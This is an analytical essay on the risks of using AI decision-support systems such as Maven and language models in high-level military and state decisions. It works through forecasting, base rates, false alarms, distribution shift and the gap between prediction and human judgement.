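# AI models in high-level military and state decisions: the case for caution

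## How models built on pooled data reach senior decision-makers

AI models now supply some of the information that presidents, ministers and senior commanders use to make strategic decisions, which are choices about war, crisis, national policy or the overall use of force. The models forecast events, combine intelligence from different sources, summarise documents and propose courses of action. They learn or draw their answers from aggregated (or pooled) data, which combines records from many sources, places or periods. Armed forces call such software a decision support system because a person still makes the formal decision.

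Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, found no clear definition in the literature of the systems that bring pooled data to decision-makers, and described them by six functions. The software takes in and organises data of every kind, generates information to suit each user's role, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates some of the steps that follow a decision, gives many users the same body of knowledge, and connects to older systems so that nobody has to type data in twice. The useful output for an air defender is a list of approaching aircraft, while for a commander responsible for a whole region it includes unusual behaviour by an adversary, an assessment of the risk and suggestions for deterrence.

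Advice to a regional commander can bear directly on decisions about war. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) describes AI work on such decisions as a ladder. At the bottom, software spots vehicles in an image, a job for junior staff. Higher up, it finds patterns in enemy movements, as trained analysts do. At the top, it does the work of senior analysts, offering probable scenarios and perhaps a recommendation. The paper also explains that failure at the top is hard to recognise, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the model's bad advice about starting a war, whereas when a military code fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it.

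### Three kinds of system

A statistical forecasting model uses records of past cases to estimate the probability of a defined event, such as a coup or a border clash. It compares the cases in which the event happened with those in which it did not, gives weight to the features that distinguish them, and applies those weights to the current situation. Much of the estimate depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs across all comparable cases.

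A data-fusion system puts records from incompatible sources in one place. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops for the US military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Separate image-recognition models find vehicles and other objects in satellite and drone footage, and Maven shows them on a map.

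A large language model is an AI system that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and give recommendations in ordinary language. It can run on top of a data-fusion system, as it does in Maven. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, has described language models that take in thousands of detections, pick out patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. An adversary's intent is harder to verify than the position of a truck, which a second photograph can confirm.

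### From a sensor to a leader's desk

Suppose a satellite photographs twelve missile launchers outside a depot. The claim that there are twelve launchers is at first very close to the evidence, because anyone with access to the picture can count them. An image-recognition model then draws a yellow box around each launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label with the image still on the screen. In the workflow that CSIS describes, a human check is easiest at this point.

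The next step is fusion. Maven places the launchers on a map beside radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports, and a user can move between them without leaving the program. Anyone with the time and the clearance can still open the photograph, but clearance does restrict access to original material. HeliOps quoted General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, on crew members who used AI bots during the war with Iran to convert Top Secret intelligence to the Secret level and make it available in aircraft. Conley said human operators would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get such material to a crew. The bots saved a lot of time, but whoever read the result in the cockpit had a derived version instead of the original.

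The biggest change comes when a model turns the map into a statement, for instance that the launchers and the radio traffic around them suggest preparation for an attack. The statement may be right, but the model has moved from twelve objects that anyone could count to an inference about a government's plans. To test that inference, a reader must know which records the model used and which it left out. This information is part of the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it on the way.

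Staff officers then shorten the material, increasingly with software. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that the Marines have replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, described a similar practice on GenAI.mil, the US defence department's platform for commercial language models. A model can therefore end up using another model's summary as a source. By the time a leader reads about the launchers, they may take up only a clause in a one-page brief, and the leader can trace the claim back to the photograph only by asking someone.

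A shared display could make it easier for senior leaders to check the original evidence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven gives everyone from the forward operator to the President the same view (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In principle, a President could open the image that the analyst saw, but Stanley did not say whether senior leaders do this.

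### What is in use in late 2026

American policy strongly favours military adoption of AI. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, committed to becoming an "AI-first" force and set up seven lead projects. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for work ranging from planning campaigns to executing strikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models available to users within 30 days of their public release. The department's announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists the same seven projects.

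GenAI.mil is another of the seven. The Department of War's launch page describes it as secure for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added later and that the intended uses include planning and policy papers. Stanley reported 1.2 million users in May, and by September Graham (2026) reported a far higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Neither figure measures how many of those users' drafts were used in a senior decision.

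Evidence about Maven's use in the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, varies in quality. Stanley's official testimony directly credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was vaguer. In a March video, covered in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he praised "advanced AI tools" without naming any. Two months later, in *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region*, Cooper (2026) gave the Senate a total of more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days but did not mention AI.

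The most striking claim has the weakest support because it comes from unnamed sources. They told the Washington Post that Maven, together with the language model Claude, had generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relayed the account and noted that the Pentagon had not responded and that Claude's maker, Anthropic, had declined to comment. Anthropic was by then in dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use.

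Maven's spread is better documented. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that a memo gives the system permanent funding and that every regional command already had it. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. Breaking Defense reported that users went through 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments that a language model processes) a day during the air war. These accounts all concern how to fight the war, and none of the officials described a model that advised on whether to start it.

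Chinese documents come nearer to the strategic level, but they establish only that the military wants strategic forecasting, not that any commander uses it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Some sought software to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Others sought help with setting military objectives and allocating resources. Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues examined had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were for experiments. The collection does not include classified purchases.

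### Informing, recommending and deciding

A model informs when it reports what is there or what is likely, recommends when it proposes or ranks actions, and decides when its output takes effect without a person choosing it. Maven has moved from informing towards recommending. It began as a tool that identified objects of interest, and it now also tracks targets and recommends available weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026). Officers insist that it does not decide. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, commanders distinguish AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them, and Cooper promised in March that humans would always make the final decisions.

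That promise can hold while much of the choice passes to software, because a commander can reject any option on the list but never gets to consider one the software didn't generate. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), who favours the technology, treats filtering information and ordering options as ways to narrow an adversary's choices. They also narrow the choices of the commander who relies on the system. Annett proposes that the human's position change with the pace and risk of events: "in the loop" where a decision commits the state, "on the loop" where a person supervises and can intervene, and "near the loop" where a person shapes the aims and thresholds. Conley used "on the loop" for the intelligence transfers in the Iran war, in contrast to having people in the process the whole time.

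Pace also matters. More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours averages about one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer, since many officers can work in parallel and, according to the Washington Post, target selection began before the war. Still, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the time available for review was exceedingly small, but he gave no measurements. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is unknown how much each factor contributed.

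Whether an approval amounts to a decision depends on how long the reviewer had, whether they opened the underlying evidence, and how often reviewers changed or rejected the model's recommendations, all of which an armed force could record. A high acceptance rate alone proves little, because the recommendations may be good. But if officers also approve within seconds without opening the evidence, they have in practice delegated the decision.

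### The adopters' case

The first reason models reach senior decision-makers is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that before such tools existed, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing them. Without models, then, nobody would look at many of the images.

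Stanley testified that the time needed to coordinate targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. The most famous figure comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the targeting work of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS places the comparison in exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and cite an analysis by their own centre and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The figure compares peacetime work with wartime work, and it measures a team's output, not whether the team chose the right targets. Still, even if the number of people needed with Maven were ten times higher, 200 people would be doing the work of more than 2,000.

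Adopters can also point to human error. Despite large staffs and elaborate procedures, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. A state also has a reason to buy even a product it doubts if it expects its rival to act faster. Hegseth's memorandum treats military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is the greater risk. The Chinese requests lend that fear some support, because Probasco and colleagues found that the Chinese military sees decision support as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

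This case is strong for finding, sorting and matching, but it weakens when the question is what a strike will achieve rather than what to hit. In May Cooper told the Senate that Iran could no longer project power across the region. In late November, however, O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking American forces and tankers, and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Feldstein argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The January memorandum encourages that confusion because it calls for monthly figures on how quickly AI projects deploy and operate. Annett, who does not oppose speed, asks for measures of decision quality.

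### Five premises of the case for caution

The argument against handing strategic judgement to these systems rests on five premises. Someone who rejects one may still accept the rest.

1. A forecast does not settle a decision. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact or future event, usually with a probability. Judgement is deciding which outcomes matter, how much, and what risks to run for them. Two leaders who accept the same 30 per cent chance of attack can reasonably choose differently, and this would remain so if the forecast were perfect.

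2. Pooled data cover rare events poorly. Great-power wars and nuclear crises are few, and the next may not resemble the last. As Müller and colleagues observe, each decision to go to war typically involves a new enemy. Statisticians call a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it distribution shift.

3. Shared systems make errors coincide. Error correlation is the degree to which two sources tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases. Ten advisers who consult one model may deliver one opinion ten times. The remedy would be independent judgement: an assessment that someone forms without sight of the model's output and, as far as possible, from different evidence.

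4. People may defer wrongly. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the output when its accuracy warrants using it, so a general warning to distrust machines is no cure.

5. No one may answer for the result. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Developers build the model, integrators fit it into an organisation, officers pass on its output and a leader approves. After a failure, Müller and colleagues note, people commonly blame either the design or the user, and the integrators escape notice.

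## Prediction and judgement: what a forecast leaves undecided

The premise that a forecast does not settle a decision comes from the economics of AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data record what is happening, and prediction fills in what is missing, such as the identity of an object in a photograph or the chance of an attack next month. Judgement weighs the possible outcomes, and action carries out the choice. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example of rain. A model may predict it, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.

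Suppose a model estimates a 60 per cent chance that the twelve launchers outside the depot are there for an attack. Whether to strike them first also depends on two things the forecast does not include: how much harm a strike would prevent if an attack is coming, and how much harm it would do if the launchers are there for an exercise.

Machine learning has made prediction much easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to raise the demand for judgement, because somebody has to decide what to do about each new prediction. In the same way, people want more butter when the price of bread falls. The exception is a task for which people can write the judgement down in advance. A hospital can do this when a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor still has to choose in each case.

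*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that AI makes the human element in war more important. War often lacks both good data and clear judgement. Logistics and administration usually have both, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best there. In targeting, the goal may be clear but the data poor, so an automated system may hit the wrong people. Intelligence staffs have plenty of data but struggle to judge what matters. Strategy and command combine poor data with difficult judgement, so people keep the advantage.

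Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) attributes much of the success of commercial AI to institutions that war may not have. Currencies, contracts and courts keep a firm's records fairly reliable and give it a common measure of gain and loss. A general faces an enemy who wants the predictions to fail. If a model becomes good at one problem, the enemy has a reason to feed it false data or change the problem.

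Prediction and judgement raise each other's value, as bread and butter do, only as long as judgement is not too difficult. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) reaches this result by modelling a choice between a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Judgement in this model is the effort of working out the payoffs. A decision-maker who cannot work them out takes the safe action whatever the forecast, so a better forecast is worth nothing. By the same logic, a government that has not worked out what it wants from a war will gain little from better forecasts of how the war will go.

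### When a forecast justifies action

A simple rule shows how the parts fit together. Let p be the probability that a threat is real. Let B be the net benefit of acting if it is real, which means how much better off the state would be than if it had done nothing. Let C be the cost of acting if the threat is not real, again compared with doing nothing. Acting brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. That is the same as

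p > C / (B + C).

Doctors call this rule the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to find how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. The threshold can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

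If the forecast is 0.6 and C is a quarter of B, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2, and the leader should act. If C is nine times B, the threshold is 9/(1 + 9), or 0.9, and the leader should hold back. A better model that raised the forecast to 0.8 would change neither choice, but a new view of C could reverse either.

Moving aircraft to other bases for a week does little harm if the warning is false, so a probability of 0.2 or less may be enough. A first strike on a nuclear-armed state would need a probability close to 1, if any probability could justify it. A leader who believes the state must never run a certain risk can express this by setting C so high that no realistic forecast reaches the threshold.

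The rule assumes that probabilities and payoffs are independent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using it where they are not. Their examples are medical, but in a crisis the assumption can also fail because acting can change p. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, points out that carrying an umbrella won't keep it from raining, while governments do react to one another's moves. Moving bombers forward might deter an attack, or it might convince the other side to attack before the bombers are ready. A single figure for the chance of war is then of limited use, and the leader needs separate forecasts for acting and for waiting.

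The search for Osama bin Laden shows how leaders handle such numbers. In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him estimates of the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team put it as high as 95 per cent, the agency's deputy director said 60 per cent, and a few people went as low as 30 or 40 per cent. Obama complained that the discussion left him more confused instead of more certain, and concluded that the odds were about even. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) argues that, for choosing between actions, a range like this always implies a single number. It compares the problem to drawing from one of two urns without knowing which is which. If one urn gives a 40 per cent chance of a prize and the other 80 per cent, the overall chance is 60 per cent.

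A week after the raid, Obama told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation", in a clip that WUSF (2014) later broadcast. The rule favours a raid at p = 0.55 if C is less than about 1.2 times B, and at p = 0.4 if C is less than two-thirds of B. The disagreement among the advisers could therefore have mattered a great deal or not at all, depending on how Obama weighed the benefit of catching bin Laden against the harm of raiding the wrong house in a country that was formally a partner. WHYY's *Obama’s decision-making on bin-Laden raid* notes that the vice president and the defense secretary advised against the raid. Advisers can reach opposite recommendations because they disagree about p, about B and C, or about both, and a vote doesn't show which.

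Obama could also have waited for better intelligence. To help with that choice, Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend also reporting an estimate's responsiveness, which is how far it might move if more evidence came in. If one more week of surveillance could move a forecast of 0.6 to 0.9 or 0.2, that is a reason to wait, provided waiting is safe, but if nothing is likely to change the forecast, that is a reason to decide now.

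A forecast does not help a leader choose what to value. Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that the hardest judgement in national security is deciding what is worth killing and dying for, and how much risk to accept when threatening an opponent. A state wants more power, lower costs, more influence and less uncertainty, but it cannot have all of them. A government that wants to change the status quo probably has to accept a greater risk of war, and one that puts stability first may have to give up some influence. A model can estimate the consequences of either policy, but the government still has to choose between them.

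### What military commanders contribute

When political leaders consider using force, senior commanders advise them on what the adversary can do and intends to do, what military options exist, and what would probably follow from each. Their advice on the adversary's intentions gives the leader an estimate of p. How they frame the options determines what "acting" and "doing nothing" mean, and B and C both depend on that comparison. If the only alternative to an air strike is to do nothing, the strike may look better than it would beside a blockade or a private warning. Their advice on consequences provides the facts behind B and C, such as the likely number of deaths, but the leader still has to decide how to weigh those deaths against other aims.

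Much of this work is prediction, and models could help with it. Software could check plans against terrain, weather, the condition of each side's forces and the civilians nearby, which is more than a tired staff can keep in mind. The US Army's 2023 handbook on military decision-making allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop only one course of action, and acknowledges that the choice is then often intuitive. A model that produced four sound plans in the same time would give the commander more to choose from.

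Human intuition is not always a good substitute either. Sjøgren (2022) interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and concluded that they make key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Psychologists find that good intuition is specific to a field and takes long practice, in conditions where people can fail safely and learn why. An officer can rehearse a river crossing many times, but hardly anyone gets to practise advising a president on whether to start a war, so there is less reason to trust an experienced general's instinct on the decision to go to war.

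### A recommendation nobody can explain

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) presents a hard case for anyone who wants to leave judgement to commanders. It predicts that advanced AI will propose brilliant strategies that look disastrous to experienced officers. Its example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. A commander who rejects such advice may lose to an enemy who follows it. Asking the system to explain its advice may not help, because it can produce a comforting account that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

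Hill and Blair's military example is Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi. In their account, Grant cut his own supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected defeat but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

This story is weakest on supply lines. The American Battlefield Trust's *Grant's Vicksburg Supply Line* calls it a popular myth that Grant cut loose from his base. Rubis and Ryan (2016), in *Cutting loose with expeditionary logistics in the Vicksburg Campaign*, describe a main supply base at Grand Gulf, from which escorted wagon trains carried ammunition and supplies to the army for three weeks. A writer on the campaign told HistoryNet that hundreds of wagons a day used the roads behind Grant's troops, though Grant did not keep the line open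 for long. His plan was certainly risky, but the most reckless part of the story is largely untrue, and a sceptical officer could have found that out by counting wagons. Hill and Blair also picked a plan that worked, and a fair test would include alarming plans that failed.

Still, their problem would remain if Vicksburg had never happened. A commander can sensibly follow a plan without understanding why it would work, just as a patient can take a drug that trials show is effective even if nobody understands how it works. In the rule, p is now the chance that the plan succeeds, and an officer who thought it was one in ten should raise that estimate if the system has often been right when officers were sure it was wrong.

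Hill and Blair would build that trust by having several separately developed AIs work on the same problem. If they agree, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people look into why. The idea comes from the artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations match. Agreement is good evidence about p to the extent that the systems are independent, but it cannot set the threshold. In Go, the rules define winning, and nobody dies when a player loses. But in war, several models all told to take a city quickly could agree on a plan that sacrifices an army the government cannot replace.

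A plan that looks disastrous to experts usually risks a large loss. If the loss from failure would be nine times the gain from success, the plan is worth following only if its chance of success is above 0.9. Even with no failures, it would take 29 comparable trials to be 95 per cent confident of that. Real wars do not provide that many. Simulations can, but they justify confidence only to the extent that they resemble the war. A commander may therefore reasonably follow an unexplained recommendation when failure would do little harm or could be reversed, but should refuse most recommendations that risk an army. In both cases, the commander has to know what the plan puts at risk, even without knowing why it should work.

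### Values inside the forecast

So far B and C have come in after the forecast, but critics can fairly reply that value choices enter much earlier, beginning with what an organisation decides to measure. During the Vietnam War, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used the count of enemy dead as a measure of progress. Even a model that predicted that count perfectly would have been a poor guide to whether the United States was winning. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* lists McNamara's use of the body count among the historical failures of purely numerical approaches to war.

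Value choices also determine which data exist. Brenner recounts that in 1962 American U-2 spy planes did not fly over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, since it had never done so before. The officials who kept the planes away had weighed the danger of the flights against the loss of information.

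Developers make a similar choice when they decide which errors to penalise. Suppose they build a warning system and treat a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm. By the same arithmetic as before, the best threshold for the alarm is then a probability of 0.2. A leader whose own threshold is 0.9 sees only the words "attack warning", and cannot undo the developers' choice of B and C unless somebody passes on the probability.

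Human forecasters mix values into their estimates too. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention analysts who reportedly hedge to avoid blame for wrong predictions. According to a CSIS essay, the line between machine prediction and human judgement is likely to blur further as armed forces come to depend on AI.

This objection is right about how forecasts are made. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept much of it, since they expect people to keep deciding which data to collect and which predictions to make. But a leader can often separate the judgement from the prediction. The leader can ask for the probability instead of the alert, and can ask whether "attack" includes a border skirmish, which of the two errors the developers tried harder to avoid, and what they did not measure. Some early choices will be too embedded in the data to reverse in a crisis, but a leader who knows about them can still judge how much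 the probability leaves out.

### When the model recommends an action

Language models pose a bigger problem for the theory because they give whole recommendations. In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people could exercise judgement, because an AI could not work out a human's values beyond some simple experiments. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) loosens that assumption. It distinguishes the ability to spot an opportunity from the ability to know which action to take in a given situation, and accepts that generative AI supplies aspects of both. It also finds that better tools do not always make the second ability more valuable. The claim that AI makes human judgement more valuable is therefore weaker than it was in 2020.

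A recommendation is also harder to check than a forecast. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, contrasts language models used for analysis and planning with software that identifies enemy vehicles. People can in principle find out whether an object was a tank, and retrain the software if it was not. They cannot check "strike now" in this way without first agreeing on B and C. Researchers have studied what language models recommend in simulated crises, but even a consistent recommendation may rest on values the leader does not share.

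Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that AI cannot be relied on for judgement, and Lindsay argues that it cannot make the hardest judgements in strategy. If these are claims about what AI is able to do, they become harder to defend as models improve. A language model can already write a detailed assessment of how good or bad each possible outcome of a war would be. A model might even predict what a president would choose after a week of calm reflection better than the president could on the morning after an attack.

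A better argument does not depend on what models can do. Even if a model accurately predicts what a president would value, the president is free to reject the prediction. A model can be used to propose and defend figures for B and C, but they become the state's own only when someone with the authority to commit the state adopts them and can be made to answer for them.

A leader can take responsibility for these judgements without giving them exact numbers. If the forecast gives a 0.6 probability that the threat is real, a recommendation to strike makes sense only if C, the harm the strike would do if the threat were not real, is less than one and a half times B, the harm it would prevent if the threat were real. Staff officers can work out that ratio in a minute and ask the leader whether the condition holds. A leader who answers no has a reason to reject the recommendation while accepting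 the forecast.

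## What pooled data can show about rare events

To apply the threshold rule to a strategic event, someone has to estimate the event's probability from very few cases. The usual remedy is to pool records from many places and periods.

Twenty years without an attack on a border do not prove that the danger there is small. If the true chance of an attack were 13 per cent a year, 20 quiet years would still happen about one time in 16. If that border and 99 others had ten attacks in total over the same 20 years, the pooled base rate would be ten in 2,000 border-years, or 1 in 200. If the borders are alike, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 110, a far better estimate than one quiet border could give.

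Pooling also reduces noise. One border's police log may miss a raid while another's counts one twice, and over many records such mistakes partly cancel out, unless most of the records err in the same direction. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that the main datasets on armed conflict rely mostly on news reports. The reports are reasonably accurate about the events they cover, but nobody knows what share of the violence they miss, because coverage depends on what editors find newsworthy and whether word can reach a reporter.

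### What an average leaves out

The pooled rate of 1 in 200 holds for each border only if the borders are alike. Suppose ten of the 100 borders are in dispute and nine of the ten attacks happened there. The rate is then 9 in 200, or 4.5 per cent, on disputed borders and 1 in 1,800 on the others, so the pooled rate is wrong for every border. An analyst who knows about the disputes can split the records, but each further split leaves fewer cases, and after a few splits the analyst is back to a single border with no attacks.

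The economist Friedrich Hayek described this kind of loss in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued against central economic planning on the ground that the facts a planner needs are never "given" to a single mind. People hold them in scattered pieces, as knowledge of their own time and place. To produce a statistic, an office has to treat unlike things as alike, and the differences it drops may be the ones that matter for the decision. For instance, a table may list twelve missile launchers at a depot when a mechanic there knows that four have no engines.

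Hayek was writing about figures in tables, but a language model can also read the mechanic's messages, along with millions of others, if an intelligence service has them. The American contractor Rhombus Power draws on more than 5,000 streams of open data in 250 languages, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). Hayek's argument is weaker now than it was in 1945, because much of the detail that would have stayed local then can now reach a central office.

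Pooled data can still miss knowledge that nobody has written down or that people hide. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* reports that the Soufan Centre, a non-profit in New York, seeks undercover access to the group chats of organisations that advocate political violence, because their members rarely express the same feelings in public. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told the magazine that the available data often miss what sets off a crisis. For example, growing inequality may matter less than a change in how people see it.

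Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot and let prices coordinate them. This does not work for war, because no price reflects what a foreign general staff intends, and no government can leave the choice of war to the people who live nearest the border. For strategic decisions, his essay is a reason to ask people with local knowledge before acting on a pooled figure, but it does not show that the figure is worthless.

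### What an alarm is worth

The same 2,000 border-years can be used to work out how seriously to take a warning. Suppose a model raises an alarm before 90 per cent of attacks, and also in 5 per cent of the years when no attack comes. It catches nine of the ten attacks. It also raises about 100 false alarms, which is 5 per cent of the 1,990 quiet years. Only nine of roughly 109 alarms therefore come before an attack. In symbols,

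P(attack | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.08.

When the model raises an alarm, the chance of attack is about 8 per cent, but a leader who hears that the model catches 90 per cent of attacks may easily take the alarm to mean a 90 per cent chance. The alarm is still useful because it raises the estimate from 0.5 per cent to 8 per cent. In a year without an alarm, the chance of attack is only about 1 in 1,900. By the threshold rule, an 8 per cent chance justifies acting if the harm from acting on a false threat is less than about one-eleventh of the benefit of acting on a real one. That might be true of moving aircraft but not of a first strike.

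Catching all ten attacks instead of nine would raise the chance of attack after an alarm only to 9 per cent, while cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 1 would raise it to 31. Buyers should therefore ask about false alarms first. They should also distrust a single figure for accuracy, because this model is right in 95 per cent of years, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.5 per cent. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, list using plain accuracy for rare outcomes as one of the errors that make models look better than they are.

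Local knowledge can greatly change how likely an attack is after an alarm. The pooled estimate is 8 per cent, but if the model has the same error rates everywhere, the chance is 46 per cent on any of the ten disputed borders and about 1 per cent on any other border.

All of this assumes that the base rate is known. If the estimate came from one attack in 200 periods, instead of ten in 2,000, its 95 per cent interval would run from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36, and the chance of attack after an alarm could be anything from 0.2 to 34 per cent. It would also be impossible to measure a 90 per cent detection rate from a single attack. For nuclear crises and wars between great powers, the number of cases is closer to one than to ten.

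### When the future differs from the data

Even a well-measured rate describes the past, and conditions change. Small differences can be enough to cause distribution shift. Kapoor and Narayanan cite models that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse at another because the two hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. Changes in war are usually larger. A new missile can make a surprise attack practical for the first time, or a new leader may accept risks that the last one refused. The records can also change while the world stays the same. For example, violence in a region can seem to fall because reporters have left.

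Developers can create artificial cases when real ones are scarce. This works for self-driving cars, which developers can train on simulated roads, but Brenner notes that synthetic data imitate the statistical properties of historical data. A thousand artificial crises generated from five real ones therefore add little information about a sixth that is unlike them.

An adversary can cause the shift on purpose. An attacker who learns which signs trigger the alarm can avoid them. This could, for example, lower the detection rate from 90 to 30 per cent while false alarms continue as before. The developers may not find out for years, because attacks are so rare. Brenner also quotes a paradox named after the scholar Michael Handel: the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and the safer it becomes for the attacker. An attacker may therefore choose a form of attack because its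 base rate is low.

An adversary can also plant data. Zachery Tyson Brown, a former US defence intelligence officer whom Bajak quotes, compared intelligence analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing pieces and adding pieces from a different puzzle. American officials also worry that an enemy could tamper with the models themselves. Jack Rooney, who runs an intelligence firm in Dubai, told The Economist that disinformation is making social media less useful for prediction. A system that relies only on open sources is especially exposed, because the adversary can publish in them too.

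A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If a government reads a warning of an attack and deters it, the warning will look like a false alarm. If a regime reads a forecast of unrest and arrests the opposition, the arrests may start the unrest and make the forecast look good. Once leaders act on forecasts, a simple count of hits and misses no longer measures how good the forecasts were. Scognamillo warned that forecasts could prompt such crackdowns. The International Organisation for Migration published its forecast of displacement in Somalia in less geographical detail than it had. A precise map there could draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people.

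### The record of conflict forecasting

One of the best-documented forecasting systems is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University developed. It forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month, up to three years ahead. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted it.

In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) counted no deaths in 87 per cent of the monthly records for countries, and in 99 per cent of those for squares of land about 55 kilometres across, so they want forecasters to give a range of outcomes with probabilities. A government would prepare very differently for one or two almost certain deaths than for a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none, but an average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean either.

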